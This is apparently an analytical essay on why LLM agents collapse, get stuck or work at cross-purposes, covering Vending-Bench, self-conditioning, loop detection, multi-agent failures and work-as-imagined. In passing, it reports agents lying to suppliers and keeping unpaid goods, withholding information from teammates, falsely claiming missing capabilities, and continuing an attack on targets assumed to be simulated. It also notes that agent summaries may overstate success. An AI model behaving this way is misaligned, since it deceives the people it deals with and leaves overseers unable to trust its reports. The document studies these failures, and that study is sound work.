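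The figures in the "spare" column are too high because they leave out future repairs. If the tokens used per repair keep rising at the same rate, ten repairs take 110,000 tokens and the whole job takes 260,000, so the budget was never large enough. The trend is fairly clear by the third repair, when the agent still has 143,000 tokens and can respond.

Suppose the agent could find and remove the cause of the faults using 20,000 tokens. If it does so after the third repair, it finishes with 18,000 tokens to spare. After the fifth it has exactly enough, and after the sixth it has too few. The scaffold could give a useful warning by tracking how many tokens each repair uses, since that number rises long before anything fails.

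### Vending-Bench

The best-known evidence of agents collapsing in long runs comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on its office shop. *Vending-Bench* tested nine models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent stands in for a human worker and fills the machine on request.

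A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, but the model's context includes only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent can also keep notes. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and the table shows the averages.

| Model | Final worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until history was full |
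|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

One person tried the task for five hours without preparation and ended with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged far more, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

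Many of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods came later that day, so its instruction to fill the machine failed. It could have solved the problem by checking again that evening.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead searched for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily demands with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold couldn't execute, and didn't make a proper call for about 1,300 messages.

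### Whether the collapses followed exhaustion

In decompensation, coping with a growing disturbance uses up a resource, and the system collapses when that resource runs out. More of the resource should therefore postpone the collapse. These runs look like decompensation because some agents traded steadily for weeks before they failed, but that pattern alone doesn't show that a resource ran out. The obvious candidates in Vending-Bench are money and context.

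A shortage of money doesn't explain the most dramatic cases. The Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI still had $476 of its original $500. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting balance. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a real shortage caused by a $5 daily fee ended every run within 100 days, but removing the fee did not increase sales.

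Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day sales stopped and the day the history reached its limit, and they concluded that growing context can't be the whole explanation. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, however, the other eight rows of their table give a correlation of about 0.81. Even this higher correlation doesn't prove that a full history causes the collapse, because both days also depend on how many messages an agent uses per simulated day.

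The timing is better evidence. On average, Sonnet kept selling products until 51 days after its history was full, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its history was full. A full history also doesn't stop the agent, because the oldest text drops out. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a history of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, the agents with more room did worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if exhaustion were the cause. This result is suggestive at best, because each setting had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

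"Decompensation" is only an analogy for these collapses, because the agents mostly had money and room left but were wrong about where the goods were. One recovery supports this reading. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. This explained the failure, and the agent went back to selling without having gained any new resources.

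### Errors that lead to more errors

Vending-Bench can't show whether long records harm an agent because of their length or because of what they contain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler task to separate the two. Each model had a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, it received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

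If each step succeeded with the same probability p, and a single error ruined the task, the number of steps a model could complete with probability s would be

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so small gains in accuracy would allow much longer tasks.

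However, accuracy fell as the task went on. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being free of errors by turn 15.

To find out why accuracy falls over a long task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the earlier answers had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length alone barely reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, but errors in the earlier answers still reduced it.

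This probably happens because much of a model's training consists of predicting the next piece of text. After many correct totals, the most likely continuation is another correct total, but after many wrong ones, it may be another wrong total. This tendency to continue a pattern also lets a model learn from examples in its instructions, so developers can't simply remove it.

By contrast, the Qwen3 models, which were trained to reason before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains such models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each answer depend less on those turns.

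Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests and judged that about 20% of the failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in household tasks resembled self-conditioning. In Rahman's terminal runs, agents were far more likely to take a wrong step after another wrong step than after a correct one, which also fits self-conditioning. But a difficult stretch of work also produces several mistakes in a row. Only an experiment that changes the record of earlier steps and keeps the task the same can distinguish the two explanations.

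Irrelevant text can also do damage. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a counter by writing it down and reading it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the context harmed the counter far more than they harmed the small processing task the model did at each step. A coding agent might still write good code late in an episode but lose track of which files it has finished.

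One remedy that Sinha and colleagues tried comes closest to real decompensation, in which compensation works until it uses up a limited resource and performance collapses. They told models to recheck the previous total before adding the next number. Gemma models that wrote out their steps became more accurate in the early turns. But rechecking used more tokens per turn, so the context window filled sooner and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without rechecking. Repeating the test with a larger window would show whether the collapse comes later.

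### Repeating what has just failed

Fixation is easiest to measure when an agent repeats a failing command. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted the runs in which an agent made exactly the same call at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs and another in 28.9%. The repetition often came shortly before the agent gave up.

Some of this repetition may have been sensible. *Same Error, Different Recovery* treats repeating a call as correct after a dropped connection, if repeating it is safe, but as wrong when the error message names a value to change. Counting identical calls also misses cases where an agent rewords its command but keeps the same mistaken plan.

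Error messages discourage repetition less than one might expect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that could choose among four actions. The probability of choosing a particular call was 0.06 before the model had tried it and 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. To separate the effect of the error from the effect of having the call in the record, the paper also tested a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without giving its result. The text of the call made the model more likely to repeat it, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals, and the paper concludes that the models were not simply failing to read the error.

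An easy remedy may be for the scaffold to describe the failed call instead of quoting it. Doing so removed 76% of the effect, and the models' most likely output no longer repeated the call exactly. The agent still learned what had gone wrong. The result comes from small models, so an operator would have to check whether it applies to a large one.

Repetition can also cause exhaustion. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent tried to open a puzzle called the Lockbox and kept repeating sequences of three or more actions. It eventually broke out of these loops but often used up its permitted actions before solving the puzzle. Noise in the agent's observations was associated with fewer loops, possibly because varied input leads to varied output. An operator who saw only that the agent had run out of actions might double the limit, and the agent would use some of the extra actions to repeat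 itself.

In Woods and Branlat's account, getting stuck is a result of past success. The database agents that gradually stopped testing their answers, after a series of earlier runs had filled their context, fit this account better than an agent that repeats a call that has never worked.

### Early assumptions and outdated knowledge

An agent can also hold on to a belief while its commands keep changing. Laban and colleagues (2025) studied this in conversations where a simulated user revealed a task description piece by piece over several turns. On average, models did 39% worse than when they received the whole description at once. They tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that answer as further requirements arrived. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* sums up the finding as models not recovering after a wrong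 turn.

The mechanism is probably similar to self-conditioning. A premature answer may take up a page of the record, while the correction that should overturn it takes up one sentence. In Vending-Bench, the agent that mistakenly believed its goods had arrived then wrote emails and plans based on that belief, so the mistake soon dominated the record.

Other false assumptions come from training. Suppose the web shop's payment provider renamed a field after the model's training data ended. The model may write the old name because it appeared in many training examples, and return to it after an error message. This fits the idea of outdated behavior well because the old name used to be correct. The model that kept calling its old tools after researchers had replaced them behaved similarly.

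New information in the context can outweigh an agent's old knowledge but not erase it. The agents that Singh and colleagues tested regained most of the success they had lost once they knew what had changed, so giving an agent current documentation should help, at least when the operator knows what is out of date. But an agent can also explain new information away, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the date.

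### What the remedies cost

Clearing the context removes earlier errors that would otherwise lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues limited a Gemma model's context to its most recent turns, its accuracy improved, and a shorter window worked better than a longer one. But their task requires little beyond the latest total, whereas a software release can depend on something the agent did 40 steps earlier.

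A fresh context can also prevent exhaustion when the limit is the size of the context window, but not when it is the total number of tokens the operator will pay for. Suppose the 200,000-token limit in the record conversion is the size of the window. After the sixth repair, the agent could write a 5,000-token handover and continue in a new window with 195,000 tokens left. It would need only 128,000 of them for the remaining steps and the four larger repairs still to come, so it could finish.

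The handover to a new context is itself a risk, because an agent that wrongly believes its goods have arrived will probably record this as a fact and leave out the error messages that might have exposed the mistake. Listing tool outputs separately from the agent's conclusions would be safer. The agent also has to use the notes in its next context. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never retrieved them, although writing them may have helped its reasoning at the time.

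A second agent can start from the tool output without the first agent's assumptions. This requires extra model calls, and an agent that runs on the same model may make the same mistake. Taking the majority of several answers from one model seems to be a poor substitute for reasoning. Sinha and colleagues used as many tokens on majority voting as the model would have used to write out its steps, and the results improved only slightly.

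Most scaffolds can also stop an agent from outside. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a maximum number of steps, such as 50, a handler for when nothing has changed for several steps, and a check for repeated calls. The check reports a loop if

aᵢ = aⱼ and j − i ≤ W

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the calls at steps i and j, with i before j, and W is the number of steps over which the scaffold compares calls. Applied literally, this rule would flag a coding agent for running the same test before and after a repair. Comparing the results as well as the calls would avoid many of these false alarms.

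A gentler method is to tell the agent that it is repeating itself. The scaffold in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) notifies the agent after three identical calls in a row, or when a pattern of actions keeps recurring, and advises it to examine the previous result first. These notices use few tokens, but they work only if the model acts on them.

Some endless loops come from the scaffold rather than the model's judgment. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops without a limit and reported 74 potential cases, 47 of which involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one project, the scaffold kept prompting the model for a new plan until it received one it could parse. A cap on retries fixes this with almost no downside.

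Step limits also end slow runs that would have succeeded. Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting an agent continue was usually better than stopping and restarting it. A loop detector wouldn't help with the record conversion either, because every step there is new and succeeds, so the operator needs to monitor how much work the repairs take.

### Whether 2026 models still collapse or get stuck

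The strongest current models seem to have overcome the kind of breakdown seen in the original Vending-Bench, where every model eventually stopped selling on average. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives agents a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds, but also better tools for notes and reminders. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs reports no sign of degradation.

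Starting from $500, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average balance of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, ahead of Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235.

These balances can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because the task and tools have changed. They are also only a rough measure of coherence, since an agent can earn more by negotiating better or by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, but that alone doesn't mean it lost track of its business.

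An agent can stay coherent for a year and still make mediocre business decisions throughout. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a program that follows fixed inventory rules.

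Self-conditioning may also be a smaller problem now that leading models reason before they answer. However, the experiment that found no effect in reasoning models used Qwen3 models from 2025 and an arithmetic task in which the right plan never changed. It didn't test whether a reasoning model gives up a false belief about its surroundings.

The 2026 evidence on that question is less reassuring. Hidden changes still caused GPT-5.5 to fail in some runs, though its failures had several causes. Claude Mythos 5 treated its targets as simulated throughout, and more tokens or steadier tool use would only have helped it continue the attack.

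## Working at cross-purposes when several agents act together

Besides exhaustion and getting stuck, Woods and Branlat describe working at cross-purposes, in which each unit does what suits it locally but damages the whole. An operator who checks the units one at a time can miss the problem, because each may be doing its own job properly.

### How hospital units take capacity from one another

*Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, examines how emergency departments deal with the rest of the hospital. An emergency department often has to board patients, which means keeping them after it has finished treating them because the ward that should admit them isn't ready. These patients occupy beds and nurses that the department needs for new arrivals, which reduces its capacity for maneuver.

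In one case, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients until the emergency department had completed their laboratory studies or intensive therapies. A rule requiring one nurse per patient in intensive care may have encouraged this. The delays protected the unit's nurses, but the emergency department had to care for critically ill patients for longer. Research suggests that such patients do worse when they wait for intensive care.

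Stephens and colleagues call this a defensive strategy, because the unit protects its own capacity by restricting another unit or borrowing from it. Some wards also reserved beds before they needed them. Some emergency departments turned ambulances away, which pushed the load onto other hospitals, and one moved admitted patients into ward hallways without asking the wards. A study of the hallway practice found no worse outcomes for those patients, so a defensive move doesn't always cause harm.

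Hospital units can also create capacity, alone or together. One emergency department set up an area where a single nurse could monitor up to six psychiatric patients. Another gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold admitted patients waiting for a ward bed, and the inpatient services agreed to staff it. This freed emergency staff and reduced the demand for ward beds.

When one unit passes work to another, the hospital's total capacity may stay the same. Capacity falls if the transfer creates more work, for example if a patient gets sicker while waiting or staff spend an hour arguing over a bed. The study didn't measure total capacity, so it shows how units come to work against each other but not how much capacity the hospital loses.

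### Two agents and one shared file

Suppose the web shop has one coding agent for the payment page and another for the daily sales report. The page and the report both read a shared file that sets whether prices are in dollars or cents. The payment provider starts to require cents, so the payment agent changes the file. The figures in the next sales report are a hundred times too high. The reporting agent finds the changed line and restores it, which makes payments fail, so the payment agent switches it to cents again.

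Each repair is a reasonable response to a real fault and passes the agent's own tests. If a repair takes 5,000 tokens and the two agents make ten each, they use 100,000 tokens and leave the file as it was at the start. Their separate records list twenty problems as found and solved. A loop detector may miss the pattern if every repair happens in a new episode.

This loop can have three different causes, and each needs its own remedy.

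The agents may lack information about each other. If the reporting agent doesn't know why the line changed, a comment in the file explaining the change could be enough. The agent could then leave the prices in cents and convert them in its own code.

The agents' goals may conflict. If the file instead set how often the shop copies its sales data, the payment agent might make copies less frequent, because copying slows down payments, while the reporting agent might make them more frequent. They could undo each other's changes even if they understood each other perfectly.

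Or perhaps nobody present has the authority to change priorities. Both agents might recognize that payments matter more this evening, but if neither is allowed to suspend the report, they need someone who is.

In the hospital, these causes overlapped. Intensive care controlled when patients moved, but the emergency department was responsible for them until they did. Stephens and colleagues point out that this kind of split between control and responsibility lets the unit in control keep more capacity for itself and leave the other with less. To try to tell the causes apart, an operator can add the comment first, then give both agents the same goal, then name someone to decide, and see which change ends the loop.

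### What eighteen aviation cases suggest about software agents

Aircraft have carried several automated systems at once for decades. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed eighteen aviation cases to trace how mismatches developed between people, machines and the actual situation, and how they were resolved. Late, bumpy transfers of control were only one of the problems it found. The table pairs some of the findings, as Woods lists them, with invented equivalents in the web shop.

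| Finding in aviation | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|
| Automation counteracted or overruled the crew | An agent restores a setting the engineer has just changed |
| One system hid another's fault | An agent retries failed payments until the failure rate looks normal |
| Compensating for a fault led to a state that was harder to recover from | An agent keeps adding servers to offset slow code until the budget runs out |
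| Connections between systems spread a fault | A wrong stock count makes a purchasing agent order goods |
| Hidden connections defeated a backup | Two agents check a release against the same outdated file |
| The crew didn't know that the configuration had changed | The scaffold switches to a cheaper model overnight |

These findings plausibly apply to language-model agents, because they require only that programs share data or controls and that people don't see everything that is happening. The problems with alarms may apply too. In the aviation cases, safeguards sometimes missed a fault or raised a false alert, and too many alerts could hide the one that mattered. A second agent that watches the first can fail in the same ways, and the engineer then has to monitor both.

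Other findings are more specific to the cockpit. A crew can't pause the aircraft while it works out which system is at fault, and faults sometimes appeared in the phases of flight that left the least time to respond. The web shop can usually stop both agents and leave the file alone, though not for long if payments are failing. Flight crews were also central to resolving the problems, which they did by reconfiguring the automation. Agents may run overnight with nobody watching, so an operator can't assume that someone will be there to reconfigure them.

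Language-model agents also differ from flight systems in that they can read an explanation of a conflict and write one for another agent, which should make some of these problems easier to resolve. But they may respond differently when the same situation recurs, which makes their interactions harder to analyze in advance. Rayo and colleagues studied only cases in which something had gone wrong, so their findings don't show how often automated systems interfere with one another.

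### Failures in teams of language-model agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams of language-model agents often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. It presents a taxonomy called MAST, which sorts the teams' failures into 14 kinds in three groups. The conference version derives the taxonomy from 150 recorded runs and reports an agreement between annotators of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The full collection has more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks.

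An earlier version covered just over 200 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.8% of the failures in that version came from how people had specified the system, 36.9% from misalignment between agents, and 21.3% from poor checking of the result.

Misalignment between agents is a broader category than working at cross-purposes, because it includes drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification, which a lone agent can also do. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and put the whole category at 32.3%. Within it, drifting off the task was 7.4%, ignoring another agent's input 1.9% and withholding information 0.8%. These figures describe one system. MAST records what an agent did wrong, so it could miss the two agents with the shared file, which each made a sensible repair. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the related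 point that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

Cemri and colleagues, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), don't expect better models alone to fix these failures, because even organizations of capable people fail when their structure is flawed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026), a later study with newer models, gives this some support. It examined more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Most scenarios involved two to five agents. Each agent worked for a different person or organization, had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. Some groups shared a goal, such as preparing a legal document, while others had opposing interests, as when negotiating a price.

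Every agent could look up the others in a directory, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on the wording of the task. The lead agent usually asked for a missing document if the task said who held it, but otherwise it often asked nobody. One agent wrote that an expert's report was "not provided" when another agent in its directory had the file. Lead agents also submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

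Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid a calculation. In one type of failure, an agent wrongly claimed that it had no web access, and the others accepted this, so none of them tried again. Agents that succeeded at joint filings sometimes compared the exact terms first, a simple step that a scaffold could require.

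The study used its scenarios to diagnose failures, so it doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary business. It also warns that a good result for the team can hide harm to one party, for example when an agent completes a deal but reveals its own side's confidential information. An operator therefore needs to check each agent's conduct as well as the joint result.

### Groups that share a limited resource

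Conflicting goals are easier to study in a game where players share one supply, such as Commons Harvest, in which they pick apples from trees. The number of apples left on a tree affects how fast new ones grow, and a tree disappears for good once somebody takes its last apple. Picking quickly helps the individual player, but if everyone does it, no apples will be left.

In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) used this game to compare GPT-4 agents with agents trained through reinforcement learning. In some runs, they disrupted the group by removing apples one, two or three times, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing. In others, they temporarily added two bots that harvested without restraint.

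The researchers tracked the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players ate and how hungry they were. For each measure, the score for one disruption is

J = (t + F × a + G × b) / (t + a + b)

Here t is the time before the disruption, a is the time from the disruption to the worst point, and b is the time from the worst point to the end of the recovery period. F and G compare the group's results during a and b, respectively, with those of an undisturbed group. If the disruption comes at step 50, the worst point at step 100 and the end at step 250, with F at 0.6 and G at 0.8, the score is (50 + 30 + 120) / 250, or 0.8. The time before the disruption counts as perfect, so the same damage yields a higher score if it comes later.

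The researchers combine the four scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes one very low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6 instead of 0.75.

The trained agents generally coped better when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents coped better with the bots, so resilience to one disruption didn't predict resilience to the other. After the bots left, the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate, while the GPT-4 agents moved back toward their usual behavior.

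A follow-up from December 2025, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4 agents with people. It used the same nine combinations of vanishing apples and added a bot that harvested without restraint throughout. Groups played with or without communication. When they could communicate, people spoke and agents sent messages of up to 50 words. The main text doesn't give the group size.

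| Group | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| People | High resilience, even as disruptions grew | Slightly higher |
| GPT-4 agents | Sharp decline as disruptions grew | Better, but still a strong decline in the worst scenarios |

People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the agents tended to take it. In a longer game of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, human groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. The researchers didn't test the agents on it because the agents had already used up the apples within 250 steps of the shorter game.

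This is a fairly weak comparison between people and current AI, because GPT-4 is an old model and the agents received written descriptions of a game that people could see. The effect of communication is more informative, since it comes from comparing GPT-4 agents with other GPT-4 agents. Both people and agents mostly told each other what they saw and made few proposals or agreements, so the agents seem to have benefited mainly from better information.

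### Whether agents help a neighbor unprompted

Woods describes reciprocity as a unit giving up some capacity to a neighbor close to saturation and relying on getting help in return later. The emergency department that gave up a treatment area came close to this, but it had an agreement with the wards and benefited immediately.

An easier test is whether agents help when they lose nothing by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten copies of the same model over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required pieces of information that other agents held. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could send any number of pieces and keep their own copies. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it completed.

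A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted at the right time completed 204 tasks. The table shows results for five of the eight models, with output as a share of those 204 tasks. A rate above 100% for answering requests means agents also sent information nobody had asked for.

| Model | Output | Requests answered | Output with automatic requests | Output with automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
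| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

On its own, GPT-5-mini answered fewer than half of the requests. Its output reached 95.3% when the system answered every request on its behalf, so it could do the work. Yadav and colleagues also read the agents' private reasoning and found explicit decisions to withhold information, though they note that this reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

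They also attribute o3-mini's low output with automatic requests to withholding, but this is less convincing. The model answered nearly all requests in the normal runs, and withholding doesn't obviously explain why automating the requests cut its output by two thirds. The model may have struggled with the number of requests the system sent.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the failures in this game to the lack of any individual reward for helping. Conflicting instructions, missing information and lack of authority can't easily explain them, because the agents shared an objective, had a directory and were allowed to send everything. Giving senders a small bonus helped models that withheld information, and explicit instructions to request, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the task itself.

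Gemini's unsolicited messages show that a model can help without being asked, and the agents behind the Hugging Face breach shared findings on a message board nobody had set up for them. But the senders kept the information they shared, so neither case shows reciprocity. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would give up something it might need, and the evidence so far offers little reason to expect agents to do so unless someone arranges it.

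An orchestrator, a program or agent that assigns work to the others, could arrange for one agent to help another. Suppose the payment agent has 30,000 tokens left and needs 40,000, while the reporting agent has 90,000 and needs 50,000. Their margins (spare tokens divided by tokens needed) are −0.25 and 0.8. If the orchestrator moves 20,000 tokens to the payment agent, the margins become 0.25 and 0.4, so both can finish, but the reporting agent has fewer tokens left for unexpected work.

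The orchestrator has limits too. It has to know both agents' needs, and their estimates may be wrong. If it must approve every transfer, it can become saturated. A rule agreed beforehand, such as letting any agent whose margin falls below zero draw on a shared reserve, would avoid some of these problems. An agent without memory also can't recall who helped it last month, so the operator would have to keep a record of that help.

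Researchers could test reciprocity directly by giving two agents separate budgets, pushing one toward its limit, and seeing whether the other offers part of its budget without being told to. They would then have to reverse the roles in a later episode.

### When copies make the same mistake

Two checkers' misses may be independent or identical, but they will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose two agents check a release, and each misses a share p of the faults. If φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

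p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With independent misses, φ is 0. If the agents always miss the same faults, it is 1. For agents that each miss 20% of faults:

| Correlation φ | Faults both agents miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 136 |
| 1 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second agent catches only 64 of the 200 faults that the first one missed.

Copies of one model are likely to have highly correlated errors, especially when they see the same evidence. Using different models may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure differs from the φ in the formula because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. Models from the same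 company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The study compared single answers, so the correlation could be different for agents that run tests and read the results.

Agents can also become more alike by talking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized each other's forecasts and the group dropped a minority view that was correct. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, but they suggest that a scaffold should collect each agent's judgment before showing it the others'. For the web shop's release, it would also help if the agents had different evidence, so one could read the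 code while the other made a test payment.

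## Work as imagined and work as done when the improviser is an AI agent

Whoever plans for one agent to read the code while another makes a test payment has to imagine how the evening of the release will go. If the payment provider's test service is down that evening, the second agent has to skip the payment, find another way to check it, or ask somebody. Employees deal with such gaps in other people's plans all the time, and safety researchers have studied how they do it.

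In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) uses "work-as-imagined" for people's assumptions about how a job should go and "work-as-done" for what actually happens. The distinction goes back to French ergonomists of the 1950s. According to Hollnagel, nobody can prescribe work exactly, because every prescription assumes certain working conditions, and those keep changing. Makers of computer chips and medicines come close, but only by spending heavily to control the conditions. People can easily correct their assumptions about their own work because they soon notice when it doesn't go as expected. Planners who write procedures for others to follow at another place and time get little such feedback.

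The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about plans while she worked at Xerox. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts two views of purposeful action. Cognitive scientists held that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail. In the alternative view, people respond to the situation they are in, and plans derive from this. An instruction's meaning depends on the context in which somebody follows it, and Suchman considers it impossible to settle in advance. She later compared plans to maps, which don't control where a traveler goes. Svein (2023) quotes the passage in *Planer og situert handling*, a lecture note from the University of Oslo.

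The web shop's instruction to "restore the previous version if a release fails" is ambiguous when a release stops after changing the database. It could mean restoring the old code, the old database layout or both, and the engineer who wrote it never had to decide which.

### The command–adapt paradox

Managers can respond to such gaps by pressing people to follow the plan more closely or by helping them depart from it well. Woods calls the tension between these responses the command–adapt paradox. To senior managers, trouble usually looks like someone not following the procedure, so more pressure to comply seems like the remedy. But the people who do the work meet situations where the procedure is incomplete or out of date. Pressure to comply makes it harder for them to change priorities or get help. It also teaches them to hide their workarounds, so managers don't see that the plan no longer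 fits and become more confident in it.

*Guideline developers are not the only experts* gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Experienced family doctors sometimes send patients home without recording a full set of vital signs, because they can tell these patients are safe. A rule requiring the full set for everyone would turn up abnormal readings in some of these patients, and the protocol would then call for investigations they don't need. The example assumes the doctors judge correctly, but the guideline presumably exists because some doctors misjudge.

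Plans are still necessary, because people can recognize an event as abnormal only if they know what is normal. This is especially true when something fails to happen. An agent without a release checklist would have no reason to notice that the payment provider never sent its usual confirmation. Woods therefore wants organizations to make plans and stay ready to revise them.

His claim that more pressure to comply inevitably makes a system more brittle goes further than his evidence, which again comes mainly from case studies. Some rules preserve the capacity to adapt. If the web shop requires a fresh backup before every release, an agent that strictly complies has one more option when a release fails. The claim is more convincing for rules that dictate each step than for rules that keep a fallback available.

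### The log, the summary and the stated reasoning

For an agent, work-as-imagined consists of its prompt, the operator's policies, and the tests that define success. The action log records work-as-done, including each command the agent sent and the result it received, but not every effect on the outside world. Researchers who study nurses or pilots usually have to watch them in person to get a comparable record.

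When the agent finishes, it writes a summary for the engineer. This summary is work-as-disclosed, which *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) defines as what we say or write about work. *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* (Petersson, Määttä and colleagues, 2026), a study of health policy, found that official documents mostly reflected work-as-imagined and interviews mostly reflected work-as-disclosed. Only observation of meetings showed work-as-done, and it provided only a few examples. An operator who reads only the agent's summaries is like a researcher who relies only on interviews.

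Shorrock gives several reasons why people's accounts of their work differ from what they do, including lack of knowledge, difficulty in explaining technical details and fear of the consequences. An agent can lack knowledge of its own work if the scaffold has dropped the early steps from the context window. It can also have difficulty explaining the details, because a thousand commands are hard to summarize in a paragraph. Fear presumably plays no part, but training could have a similar effect if it rewards reports of success more than admissions of failure.

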